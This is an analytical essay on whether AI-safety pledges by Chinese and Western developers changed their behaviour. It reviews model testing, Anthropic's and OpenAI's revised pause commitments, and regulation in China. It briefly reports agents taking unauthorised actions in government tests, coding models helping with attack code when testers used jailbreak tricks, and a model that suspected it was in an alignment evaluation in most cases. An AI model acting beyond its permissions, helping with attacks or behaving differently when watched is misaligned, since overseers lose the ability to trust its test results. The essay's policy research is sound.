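In July 2026, two committees of the Internet Society of China, not AIIA, launched a pledge in Beijing on agents and personal data, and 31 companies signed it at the launch, according to a weekly industry digest from a Chinese engineering research centre. The signatories included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud arm, all of which had promised AIIA in 2024 to keep users' data private. Because the two promises are nearly the same, it's even harder to tell what either one changed.

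### CAICT's tests of signatories' models

CAICT tests companies' models as well as collecting their disclosures. In November 2025 it published security tests of 15 open-source coding models from the signatories Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The tests covered accidental faults in code as well as misuse, such as requests for malware.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT rated two of the models high-risk, nine medium-risk and three low-risk, and considered the risk from the remaining one controllable. In the tests, non-experts who described what they wanted in words got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when testers used more advanced tricks to get round their safeguards, and resisted 53.7% of the time when testers gave them existing code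 and asked for a malicious version.

These results don't prove that a signatory broke the pledge, which requires testing before release but sets no passing standard. Some of the 15 models may also be older than the pledge. But the results are a reason not to assume that a company that promises to test its models will release safe ones. Nearly a year after the signing, three of China's leading developers were offering coding models that often helped with attacks.

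The test can't show whether signing made any difference, because it included no models from companies outside the pledge.

Many Chinese tests also measure whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values, rather than whether it has dangerous abilities. CAICT observes that foreign evaluations tend to put more emphasis on frontier risks and malicious intentions. For example, CAICT and Ant Group jointly tested DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk".

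In China, "sensitive" content can include political speech. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines sample questions that their developers marketed as a supplement to a Chinese safety standard. Among other things, the questions test whether a model says that advocating human rights can threaten state power. Ten of the 17 original AIIA signatories had contributed to the standard. A company could work hard and in good faith on this kind of safety and learn almost nothing about whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent.

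CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, adds a category for frontier risks such as deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. The first results were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many couldn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

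CAICT's priorities may explain the slow start. Its November 2025 report on AI safety gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though potentially very severe, isn't likely soon. Concordia AI was surprised that the report didn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, since CAICT's president had warned about those dangers at the World AI Conference four months earlier.

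CAICT has also generally published its results without naming the models. This makes the results much less useful for holding signatories accountable, because a company's reputation doesn't suffer if it does badly. The British government has been more open about some of its tests. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) begins with a report from Britain's AI Security Institute of 19 unauthorised actions by agents in controlled tests. It is publicly known that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Dong, who works at Tsinghua University, was writing for readers in China, where CAICT, the main state-backed tester, seldom gives such details.

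### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Concordia AI runs its own tests instead of relying on companies' statements. In late 2025 it launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to follow models from 15 Chinese and Western developers over time. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. For each risk, Concordia AI uses benchmarks to measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves, then combines the results into a Risk Index. A more capable model gets a higher index unless its safeguards improve enough to compensate.

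*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported the first results, which covered models released over the previous year. The highest index for any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

These figures track the maximum score, which depends on one model rather than the whole industry. Suppose the riskiest model for chemical weapons scores 50, and a year later another company releases one that scores 58.5. The maximum has risen 17%, even if every other developer's models have become safer. Tracking the maximum is a sensible way to measure danger, because a criminal will choose the most helpful model available, but it's a poor way to judge whether a typical signatory has improved.

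OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude model families had consistently low risk indices in all four areas. Cyberattack risk for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax spiked early and then declined.

Those three Chinese companies all signed the AIIA pledge in December 2024, so the timing of the decline fits the pledge having caused it, but there are many other possible explanations. The companies were selling to more business customers, could copy safeguards that Western developers had already published, and had to satisfy Chinese regulators. Embarrassment over a risky early release may also have led them to improve. Checking whether similar Chinese companies that hadn't signed improved less would help separate the pledge's effect from these other causes.

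Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, wasn't among the 22 signatories on CAICT's website, yet it curbed its new model's hacking ability in October 2026. One case isn't conclusive, but it fits the prediction that some companies outside a pledge will do as much as those inside it. The Future of Life Institute's index can't be used to compare Chinese signatories with non-signatories, because all three Chinese companies it grades are AIIA signatories.

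In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Misuse is when a person gets a model to help with something harmful, so a company can reduce it by training the model to refuse. Customers, journalists and regulators can also easily check whether a model refuses. Loss of control is harder to test for and has caused fewer scandals, so the decision rule would predict less effort on it. The technical problem may also be harder. Concordia AI's finding doesn't show whether companies aren't trying or don't know what to do.

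In August Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This is compatible with the good news about misuse, because a model with much better safeguards can still give attackers more help if it has also become more capable. In an invented example, a model receives 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. An older version refuses 50, but only 10% of its answers to the rest are useful, so attackers get five useful answers. A newer version refuses 80, but 60% of its other answers are useful, so attackers get 12, more than twice as many.

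New tests or a new way of calculating the index could account for part of the severalfold rise, because Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of its platform only three weeks before. If the rise is mostly real, it is a serious problem for all the pledges, because a company can keep every promise about testing and refusals, and even improve each year, while its models become more dangerous.

Concordia AI has its own interests in Chinese safety policy. It wrote the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework with the laboratory, and its staff contributed to the technical report that applied the framework to 18 models. None of those models crossed any of the framework's red lines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an update of that report, added measures to reduce the risks. Concordia AI therefore has a stake in persuading developers to adopt thresholds and to worry about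 the dangers it measures, much as METR does in the West. It also works closely with Chinese institutions and may not want to shame companies whose cooperation it needs. Neither interest gives it an obvious reason to favour signatories over non-signatories.

### What an audit of the AIIA pledge would need

Nobody appears to have published a company-by-company audit of the 22 AIIA signatories like the one Wang and colleagues did for the White House pledge. Outsiders could do part of such an audit now. They could check the promise of transparency by collecting model descriptions and service agreements and scoring all 22 companies on the same questions. Published research would provide some evidence on the sixth commitment, and technical reports would provide some on red-teaming.

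The promises on safety teams, data and infrastructure would be much harder to score, because most of that work is internal and a company that did it might still score zero for not disclosing it.

None of the 12 companies on METR's list of company safety frameworks is Chinese. The AIIA signatories may have told CAICT how they evaluate risk, but they haven't published this in a form that METR would count. Without a framework, outsiders can't compare a model's test results with the level of risk at which its developer promised to act.

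CAICT is best placed to fill the gap because it already has the companies' answers and runs its own tests. It could publish each company's answers under the company's name, without details such as network defences, alongside the results of its model tests. That would show much more about compliance, but it would help less in estimating the pledge's effect because CAICT asked for the information only after the companies had signed. For a before-and-after comparison, it would also have to ask when each safety team, test and baseline began.

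## What companies did when a promise became costly

A company gives up much more by holding back a finished model, or by stopping work on the next one while its rivals continue, than by publishing a safety framework. Only a handful of such choices have become public since 2023. Several were retreats, and in most of those the company rewrote its promise before doing anything that would have broken it.

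### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic signed both the White House and Seoul pledges, and for years it had one of the clearest promises to stop. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards, and wrote that the policy helped the company satisfy both pledges.

The policy matched levels of model ability with sets of safeguards. If a model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic had to apply the "ASL-3" safeguards, which include protection against misuse and against criminals stealing the model. If it couldn't secure the model even with temporary measures, it would delete the weights. It would also "pause training" of any model at least as capable until it had "implemented the ASL-3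 Security Standard".

A footnote in Anthropic's policy said the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, note that the first version of the policy was stricter, allowing something like this only in an "extreme emergency".

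The promise was manageable at first. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and later described the cost as reasonable, although it had expected the security standard to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. But it also narrowed the standard that same month. The earlier wording did not require the defences to stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and version 2.2 extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question didn't depend on an employee stealing the model. That may well be right, but a company also has an obvious interest in lowering a standard it is about to be held to.

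Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in 2024. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this lapse and several others itself.

The protections required at the next thresholds looked far more expensive. Anthropic would have had to protect its models against hackers working for governments, and it wasn't clear that any company could do this alone. It was also getting harder for Anthropic to show that its models hadn't reached a threshold. On 10 February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet fully replace a junior remote researcher at the company, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. If the model had reached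 that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

Two weeks later version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that threshold along with the general promise to pause. (Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it wasn't simply avoiding the paperwork.)

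| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready for a more capable model | Pause, or use temporary measures that are just as good | No general promise to pause |
| Rivals are less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, with a public admission | Anthropic follows its own, more modest plan |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | The general promise applies | Delay as needed, until the lead is gone |
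| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | The general promise applies | Delay as needed to match them |
| Security against state hackers | Required at later thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry |

The bar for "highly capable" is very high: roughly, a model that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in one year. Anthropic wrote of its more ambitious recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

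Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. It had considered defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to achieve, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards and added a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. The goals are "not hard commitments". Outsiders have to review a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed a lot of important information from it.

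Many people who followed the company felt that it had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first, but they came to think that admitting the constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

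Anthropic has since changed the wording again, this time toward caution. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the policy doesn't cover. Because this describes an attitude, it would be hard to show that Anthropic had failed to live up to it.

It is unclear whether Version 3.0 broke the Seoul pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic can go ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. Its board and an independent trust must approve the risk report. That permission is hard to reconcile with Seoul's promise to stop. But the pledge's loose wording also lets companies change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic did so at length.

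Competition and the cost of the later safeguards best explain the retreat. Still, the old policy seems to have had an effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to comply with it. This is the company's own account, and because Anthropic wrote the policy eight months before Seoul, it isn't evidence that the Seoul pledge worked.

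### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI, which also signed both pledges, had made a similar change ten months earlier. Under its original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower on its own scale. The April 2025 revision still required safeguards before OpenAI released a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm. For a model with "Critical" capability, meaning one that could create new ways of causing such harm, it required safeguards during development as well.

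OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) then added an exception allowing the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, check that this didn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

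The cost here was only potential, in that a company that spends months on safeguards could lose customers to one that doesn't, and OpenAI wanted to be able to respond. It presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, which suggests that speed already mattered to the company. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

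The public admission is the best part of the clause because, if OpenAI keeps to it, outsiders will at least know when it has lowered its requirements. The third condition is weaker than it looks. If a rival has already released a model that helps people break into computer networks, a second model with the same ability may add little to the overall risk, so OpenAI could pass its own test and release it. Every later company could reason the same way, and these small additions could produce a total risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

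OpenAI hasn't abandoned the Preparedness Framework. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on Californian and European rules, the company says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. Adding the clause didn't break the Seoul pledge either, because OpenAI had only explained in advance how it might change its own requirements.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

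Google signed both pledges too, but its first framework was less firm than Anthropic's. Google would pause development or deployment, or introduce additional measures, if a model neared a dangerous level of ability before safeguards were ready. The February 2025 version made Google's adoption of safeguards depend partly on what other developers did. Google argued that safeguards do much less for society if only some companies have them. This is true of safeguards against the theft of model weights, for example, because a thief needs only one badly guarded company.

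Meta, another signatory of both, said in its 2025 framework that it would stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk until it could reduce the risk. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute listed Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that had "weakened or voided" promises to pause. The institute wrote in its summary that "some" of the four had pointed to competitors as a reason, but didn't specify whether Meta had. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Meta may have had a commercial motive, as the other companies may have, but the evidence for one is weakest in its case.

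### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google also made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a public report, although both pledges called for such reports.

A safety report is a much smaller burden on a company than a pause. But writing one takes staff time, and if it must come out with the model, unfinished tests can delay the launch. Google published a short model card about three weeks after it released a Gemini model in March 2025, and a longer document at the end of April. It told TechCrunch that the March version was "experimental" and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025).

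In August, sixty British parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul pledge (*60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, TIME, 2025). The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter.

The report was late by the ordinary definition of a release, because members of the public had been using the model for weeks. Google's definition made it early, since the model didn't become generally available until June. The ordinary definition seems better here, because a dangerous model does the same harm whether or not its maker labels it experimental. But the parliamentarians had chosen the pledge that was harder to enforce, since the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting after a launch. The White House text, which covers reports on "public releases", would have given them a stronger case.

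Google published the missing information four months before the protest, so the protest can't have been the reason. Complaints from researchers and journalists in April may have led Google to publish sooner. The most likely reason for the delay is that Google was in a hurry to launch and didn't expect a late report to do it much harm.

### Whether pausing alone makes anyone safer

The companies' argument against pausing alone has some merit, because a company that keeps its promise to pause can make the world more dangerous. In an invented example, a leading developer receives 1,000 requests a month for serious help with an attack, and its safeguards block 95% of them. The developer decides that 95% isn't good enough and withdraws the model. The attackers move to a rival whose model is just as capable but blocks only 60%, so 400 requests get through each month instead of 50.

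During a longer pause, the company would also lose revenue and probably some of its best researchers. It would no longer have the most advanced models to study, and some safety problems may appear only in those. Governments would give its views less weight. Meanwhile, as Anthropic puts it in version 3.0, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

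Anthropic doubts that a pause would alarm others into acting, because the evidence about the risk is so unclear. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that a more powerful model is out before they finish.

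A policy that stops work for a year when a model crosses a threshold also gives everyone in the company a reason to find that the model hasn't. Williams and Freund count this incentive among the justifications for version 3.0. A policy with milder consequences may produce more honest reports.

The example above assumes that the rival has an equally capable model. If the careful company is well ahead, attackers who lose access to its model have no equally good alternative, so withdrawing it prevents harm. Anthropic accepts this, which is why its new policy still promises a delay when it has a clear lead. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, and it may never have that evidence in an industry where several companies are months apart.

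Any company can make this argument, because each can think of itself as the careful one and can usually find a rival with a worse record. If they all reason this way, they all keep going, each to stop the others from winning.

This is why critics say that a promise conditional on rivals constrains no one, though that goes too far if taken literally. If two companies each promise to keep a safeguard for as long as the other does, both may keep it indefinitely without losing customers by doing so. But with ten companies, a single careless one can release the other nine, even if it promised nothing itself. OpenAI can invoke its clause if just one rival releases a high-risk system. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if all the relevant ones are careful and Anthropic has "strong evidence" of it. In each case the company that benefits from the exception decides whether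 it applies.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also changed its starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strict safeguards and could lower them if other companies were careless. Under the new one, it begins with modest safeguards for future models and raises them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could in theory lead to the same safeguards, but a company usually won't know exactly how careful its rivals are, so in practice its safeguards will depend on where it started.

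The 2026 calls for a pause have the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each proposal would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first, and the proposals didn't define what would trigger or end a pause.

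The companies are probably right that a long pause by one developer, with rivals close behind, would achieve little. No leading developer appears to have tried it, so both sides are guessing how rivals would react. But the companies have used this argument to justify more than it supports. It doesn't apply to promises that wouldn't make a company fall behind its rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a rule that the board must approve certain releases. Williams and Freund suggest both. And if the obstacle is that no company can act alone, companies should be lobbying hard for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing too little of this. That November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for a law that would let the government block risky training.

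### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Less than two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic held back a model anyway. In April 2026 it released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, to help them find and fix flaws in their own software. It said the model was too good at hacking for a general release. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks for them without human guidance, with some runs costing less than $50.

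No promise clearly required Anthropic to do this. Neither pledge sets a limit on hacking ability, and Anthropic had set no threshold of its own. Its 2025 policy had listed cyberattacks as a danger to watch and mentioned "tiered access controls or phased deployments" as a possible response. Version 3.0 left out both, a few weeks before Anthropic did roughly what the old policy had suggested.

Anthropic lost about two months of general sales because of the restriction. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The main criticism of the restriction was that it was also good publicity, because refusing to sell a model advertises its power. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of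 the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The danger was therefore more than a marketing story, although Anthropic may have welcomed the attention.

Fear of the consequences explains the decision better than any pledge does. If criminals had used Mythos to shut down a hospital or a bank, everyone would have known whose model it was, and the victims might have sued. Under the decision rule, the chance of detection was high and the potential damage enormous. Being ahead also meant the company risked losing less business by waiting, because customers couldn't get a comparable model elsewhere. The case therefore doesn't contradict the prediction that promises weaken under competition. A better test would be whether a company holds back a similar model just after a rival releases one.

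Government pressure came later and was much more direct. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it under an export-control directive that cited national security. In April, Anthropic may have expected such an order, but nothing in the public record shows that it did.

### Two Chinese releases

Moonshot, which signed neither the AIIA pledge nor the Seoul one, removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the model in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

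Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points out of a possible gain of 57.5, or about a sixth. This was a real sacrifice, because companies also use such skills to defend their networks, and developers like to advertise high scores. But the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse. Its method suits a developer that publishes its weights, as Moonshot did in November, because restoring missing knowledge to a downloaded model takes more work than removing its refusals. A determined group could still train the model on the material again.

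Neither pledge could have bound Moonshot, although the norms behind them may have influenced it. Official pressure is a more likely explanation. In September, China's AI regulator was drawing attention to severe risks from AI, according to Concordia AI, and on 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on some AI technologies. The proposal came only a week before the release, probably too late to affect the training data, but Moonshot may have known which way policy was moving. It also sells to foreign customers, who might hesitate to use a Chinese model with a reputation for hacking. Outsiders can't easily distinguish between these motives.

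Z.ai, by contrast, had signed both the Seoul and AIIA pledges. In September 2026 it released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Staging slows a launch but gives a developer time to find problems before everyone has the model, which is especially useful if it plans to publish the weights, because it can't take them back. However, neither pledge calls for staged releases, and Z.ai still hadn't published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. If the pledges were driving its behaviour, one would expect it to have published that framework. Caution about misuse, official expectations and ordinary product testing are about equally plausible explanations for the staging.

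### Letting governments test first

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an understanding with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that governments would help test their most advanced models before release. The understanding was looser than the later Seoul pledge, with no schedule and no agreed definition of access.

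Giving testers access to a model delays its launch, because they need time with the finished version. They may also need to see things the company would rather keep secret, and a government that finds a problem might make it public.

Five months later, Politico reported in *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything like access before release. OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models without giving the institute access. Meta's Nick Clegg objected that companies couldn't meet different requirements in every country, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Both had a point, since the institute was only months old and nobody had worked out the procedure. But these companies had let Sunak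 announce the understanding as a success.

Access improved after August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American government's AI safety institute. By the end of the year, that institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The change suggests that part of the early trouble was practical, since signed agreements with named testers worked better than a general understanding among heads of government. Companies also benefited, because government experts could test for dangers that require classified knowledge to assess, such as help with biological weapons.

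By 2026 such testing was common at some leading developers' launches. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment that summer, partly because it worked with a wide range of outsiders. Britain's institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. But a company that gives access voluntarily can still decide what testers see and for how long.

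Access is also less informative than it used to be. The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the Mythos model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good behaviour in a government test doesn't show how it will behave with customers. Governments might therefore learn less from access each year, even if companies keep the Bletchley promise in full.

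### What a few cases can't tell us

These histories are good evidence of how promises can fail without any company having to break a clear one openly. Anthropic and OpenAI changed their promises before keeping them became a burden, Google relied on a definition of "release", and the Bletchley understanding was so vague that companies could disagree about what they had agreed to do. Someone drafting a new pledge could use these cases to look for weak points in the text.

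The four or five retreats described here are poor evidence of how often promises fail, because we don't know how many times companies have faced a costly promise. A developer that delays a launch by a month to finish its safety tests may never mention it, because customers would only hear that the product was late. A developer that skips the tests has even less reason to tell anyone. The retreats described here could be most of the occasions on which a promise became costly, or a small fraction of them.

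The sample is also unfair to companies that promise a lot. Anthropic's retreat was easy to document because it had put its promise in writing, numbered the versions and published the changes. Mistral had no published framework to weaken, so it can't appear in a list like this one, even though it came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. A fairer count would start with every major model release instead of the scandals, and record what the company had promised, which tests it had finished by launch day, and whether it had changed the promise in the months before.

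## What state backing adds in China

The AIIA pledge carries no penalty for breaking it, but a Chinese company has other reasons to stay on good terms with CAICT, the ministry think tank that drafted it. CAICT tests AI products, works on technical standards and asks companies for information. How much this strengthens the pledge depends on how officials use that position and how much of the pledge Chinese law already requires.

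### How the alliance can put pressure on companies

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Sheehan, 2024), says that AIIA exists because several ministries wanted it and that CAICT leads it in practice. New America describes the alliance as "pseudo-official".

The best-documented means of pressure is certification. AIIA and CAICT evaluate and certify many kinds of AI product, from software for building neural networks to facial-recognition turnstiles. Sheehan writes that a certificate doesn't fully protect a company from the law, but it helps the company sell to government buyers and gives it a sense of where regulation is heading. A company that wants more certificates therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the organisations that issue them.

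MIIT also set up a committee on AI standards in December 2024, the same month as the pledge, with a working group on safety and governance, as Concordia AI reports. CAICT's role is also growing. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions issued rules that require companies to review the ethics of their AI projects. CAICT then announced plans to develop standards for those reviews and said it would explore opening a centre to provide them (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026). If the centre opens, signatories may end up submitting projects to the same body that collects their reports on the pledge.

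The requests for reports are also on record. In January 2020 an AIIA committee asked companies to describe any software they had for making or detecting deepfakes and to add their recommendations, and in 2025 CAICT sent signatories a request for reports.

The rest of the argument is inference. Singer thinks MIIT's backing gives the pledge "particular weight", because industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities. That sounds right, but there is no known case of a signatory losing a certificate, contract or committee seat for breaking the pledge, or of CAICT threatening such a penalty.

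Official goodwill can matter even without a threat, though. Suppose a company sells $50 million of AI services a year to government bodies, and its managers think there is a 1% chance that ignoring CAICT's request for a report would lose them those contracts. The expected loss is $500,000, which is more than the value of the few weeks of staff time a report takes, so the company sends one. Now suppose CAICT would like the company to hold back its new model for a month, which would cost $8 million in sales. The managers would agree only if they thought the chance of losing the contracts was above 16%. Vague pressure of this sort can lead companies to file many reports but hardly delay their models, which is roughly what has happened under the AIIA pledge so far.

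### From the 2019 pledges to the law

Another reason to take the pledge seriously, according to Singer, is that AIIA's involvement has tended to come before regulation. He says working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 and created a self-discipline pledge. The recommendations then "formed the foundation" for China's rules on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms (software that chooses which posts, news or products each user sees). If he is right, a company signing in 2024 had good reason to expect the new pledge to shape later law.

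AIIA seems to have drafted two pledges in that period. The general Joint Pledge, which AIIA published for comment on 31 May 2019, has 18 articles about AI as a whole. The other, which covered only recommendation algorithms, came from a committee that CAC, the internet regulator, had told AIIA to set up early that year to study AI's role in online content. In this narrower pledge, companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose, and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". Singer uses the name of the general pledge, but his description of the working groups fits the narrower one better.

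CAC and other ministries signed the binding rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021 and those on deepfakes in November 2022. The table lists some of the rules' main provisions beside the two pledges. The last column follows Sheehan, who traced the provisions' origins using Chinese news articles, government documents and conversations with people who advised on the drafting.

| Provision in the rules | Closest promise in the AIIA pledges | Other likely source |
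|---|---|---|
| Users can turn recommendations off | Respect users' right to choose | CAC's rules of December 2019, which had a vaguer version |
| Platforms steer users towards approved content | Spread a "positive and healthy" culture | Party criticism of the news app Toutiao from 2016 |
| No monopolistic use of algorithms | "Strive to break" platform monopolies | The market regulator, which co-signed the final rules |
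| Fair pay and rest for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets | Retraining for people whose jobs AI replaces | A magazine exposé on delivery riders in 2020 |
| Labels on AI-generated media | None | CAC's rules of November 2019, after an outcry over a face-swapping app |
| A government register of algorithms | None | A Chinese legal scholar's proposal of 2016, or New York City's directory of algorithms |

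The narrower pledge does resemble the rules on recommendation algorithms. The general pledge has much less in common with either set of rules. It calls for explainable algorithms, and the recommendation rules let users demand an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their rights, but explainability was a common theme in AI ethics at the time. The general pledge doesn't mention deepfakes.

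AIIA's committee worked on deepfakes, mainly by collecting examples and drafting ways to evaluate detection tools. But Tencent influenced the final rules at least as much. In May 2020 its research institute argued that "deepfake" was an unfair name for AI-generated content in general and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. CAC adopted the term and a definition so broad that it covers AI-generated text. Sheehan points out that Tencent may have got more regulation than it wanted.

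The order of events also casts some doubt on Singer's claim. CAC commissioned the committee and, by the end of 2019, had issued two sets of rules touching on the same subjects, while the committee was still in its first year. The regulator's concern seems to have produced both the pledge and the rules. Sheehan's conclusion is more modest than Singer's. He writes that the committee helped CAC learn about the technology and try out ideas, and that its pledges, standards and certificates were a "rough sketch" of the rules to come.

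So AIIA's work did help to prepare the rules, but the rules didn't grow out of the text of a pledge. (The general pledge has a closer match elsewhere. Its tenth article promises to "implement ethical reviews", and the 2026 measures made them compulsory. Seven years is a long gap, however, and the idea was hardly AIIA's alone.)

The 2024 pledge could follow a similar path. Shi Lin, the CAICT director who led the 2019 committee, also heads the safety and security committee that AIIA founded in September 2023. But the important factor in 2019 was that a regulator with the power to write rules had asked for the work. It isn't clear that any regulator asked for the 2024 pledge in the same way.

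### What Chinese law already requires

Many of the promises in the AIIA pledge overlap with duties that Chinese companies have whether they sign or not.

The most important of these is registration. A company whose algorithm can influence public opinion must register it within ten working days of putting it into service and must assess its security. This was mostly paperwork until chatbots spread in 2023, when regulators began accepting registrations only once they were satisfied that a model was safe. Registration then came close to being a licence. A draft standard from October 2023 gives an idea of the regulators' criteria. It required objectionable material to make up less than 4% of each training dataset, and more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive questions to be acceptable. Sensitive topics included ideology, politics, race and gender.

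The assessments have dealt much less with severe risks. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research, Ng described official guidance from February 2024 that told developers to pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with weapons, but included no concrete tests for them. A draft national standard that followed in May left these risks out. The final versions of China's first national standards on AI security covered only current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

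Labelling is compulsory as well. Since January 2023 companies have had to put a digital watermark in AI-generated content, plus a visible label if it might mislead people. Further labelling rules took effect in September 2025, according to the *AI Governance Handbook*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* describes proposed requirements that also covered the platforms distributing the content, which would have to add warnings.

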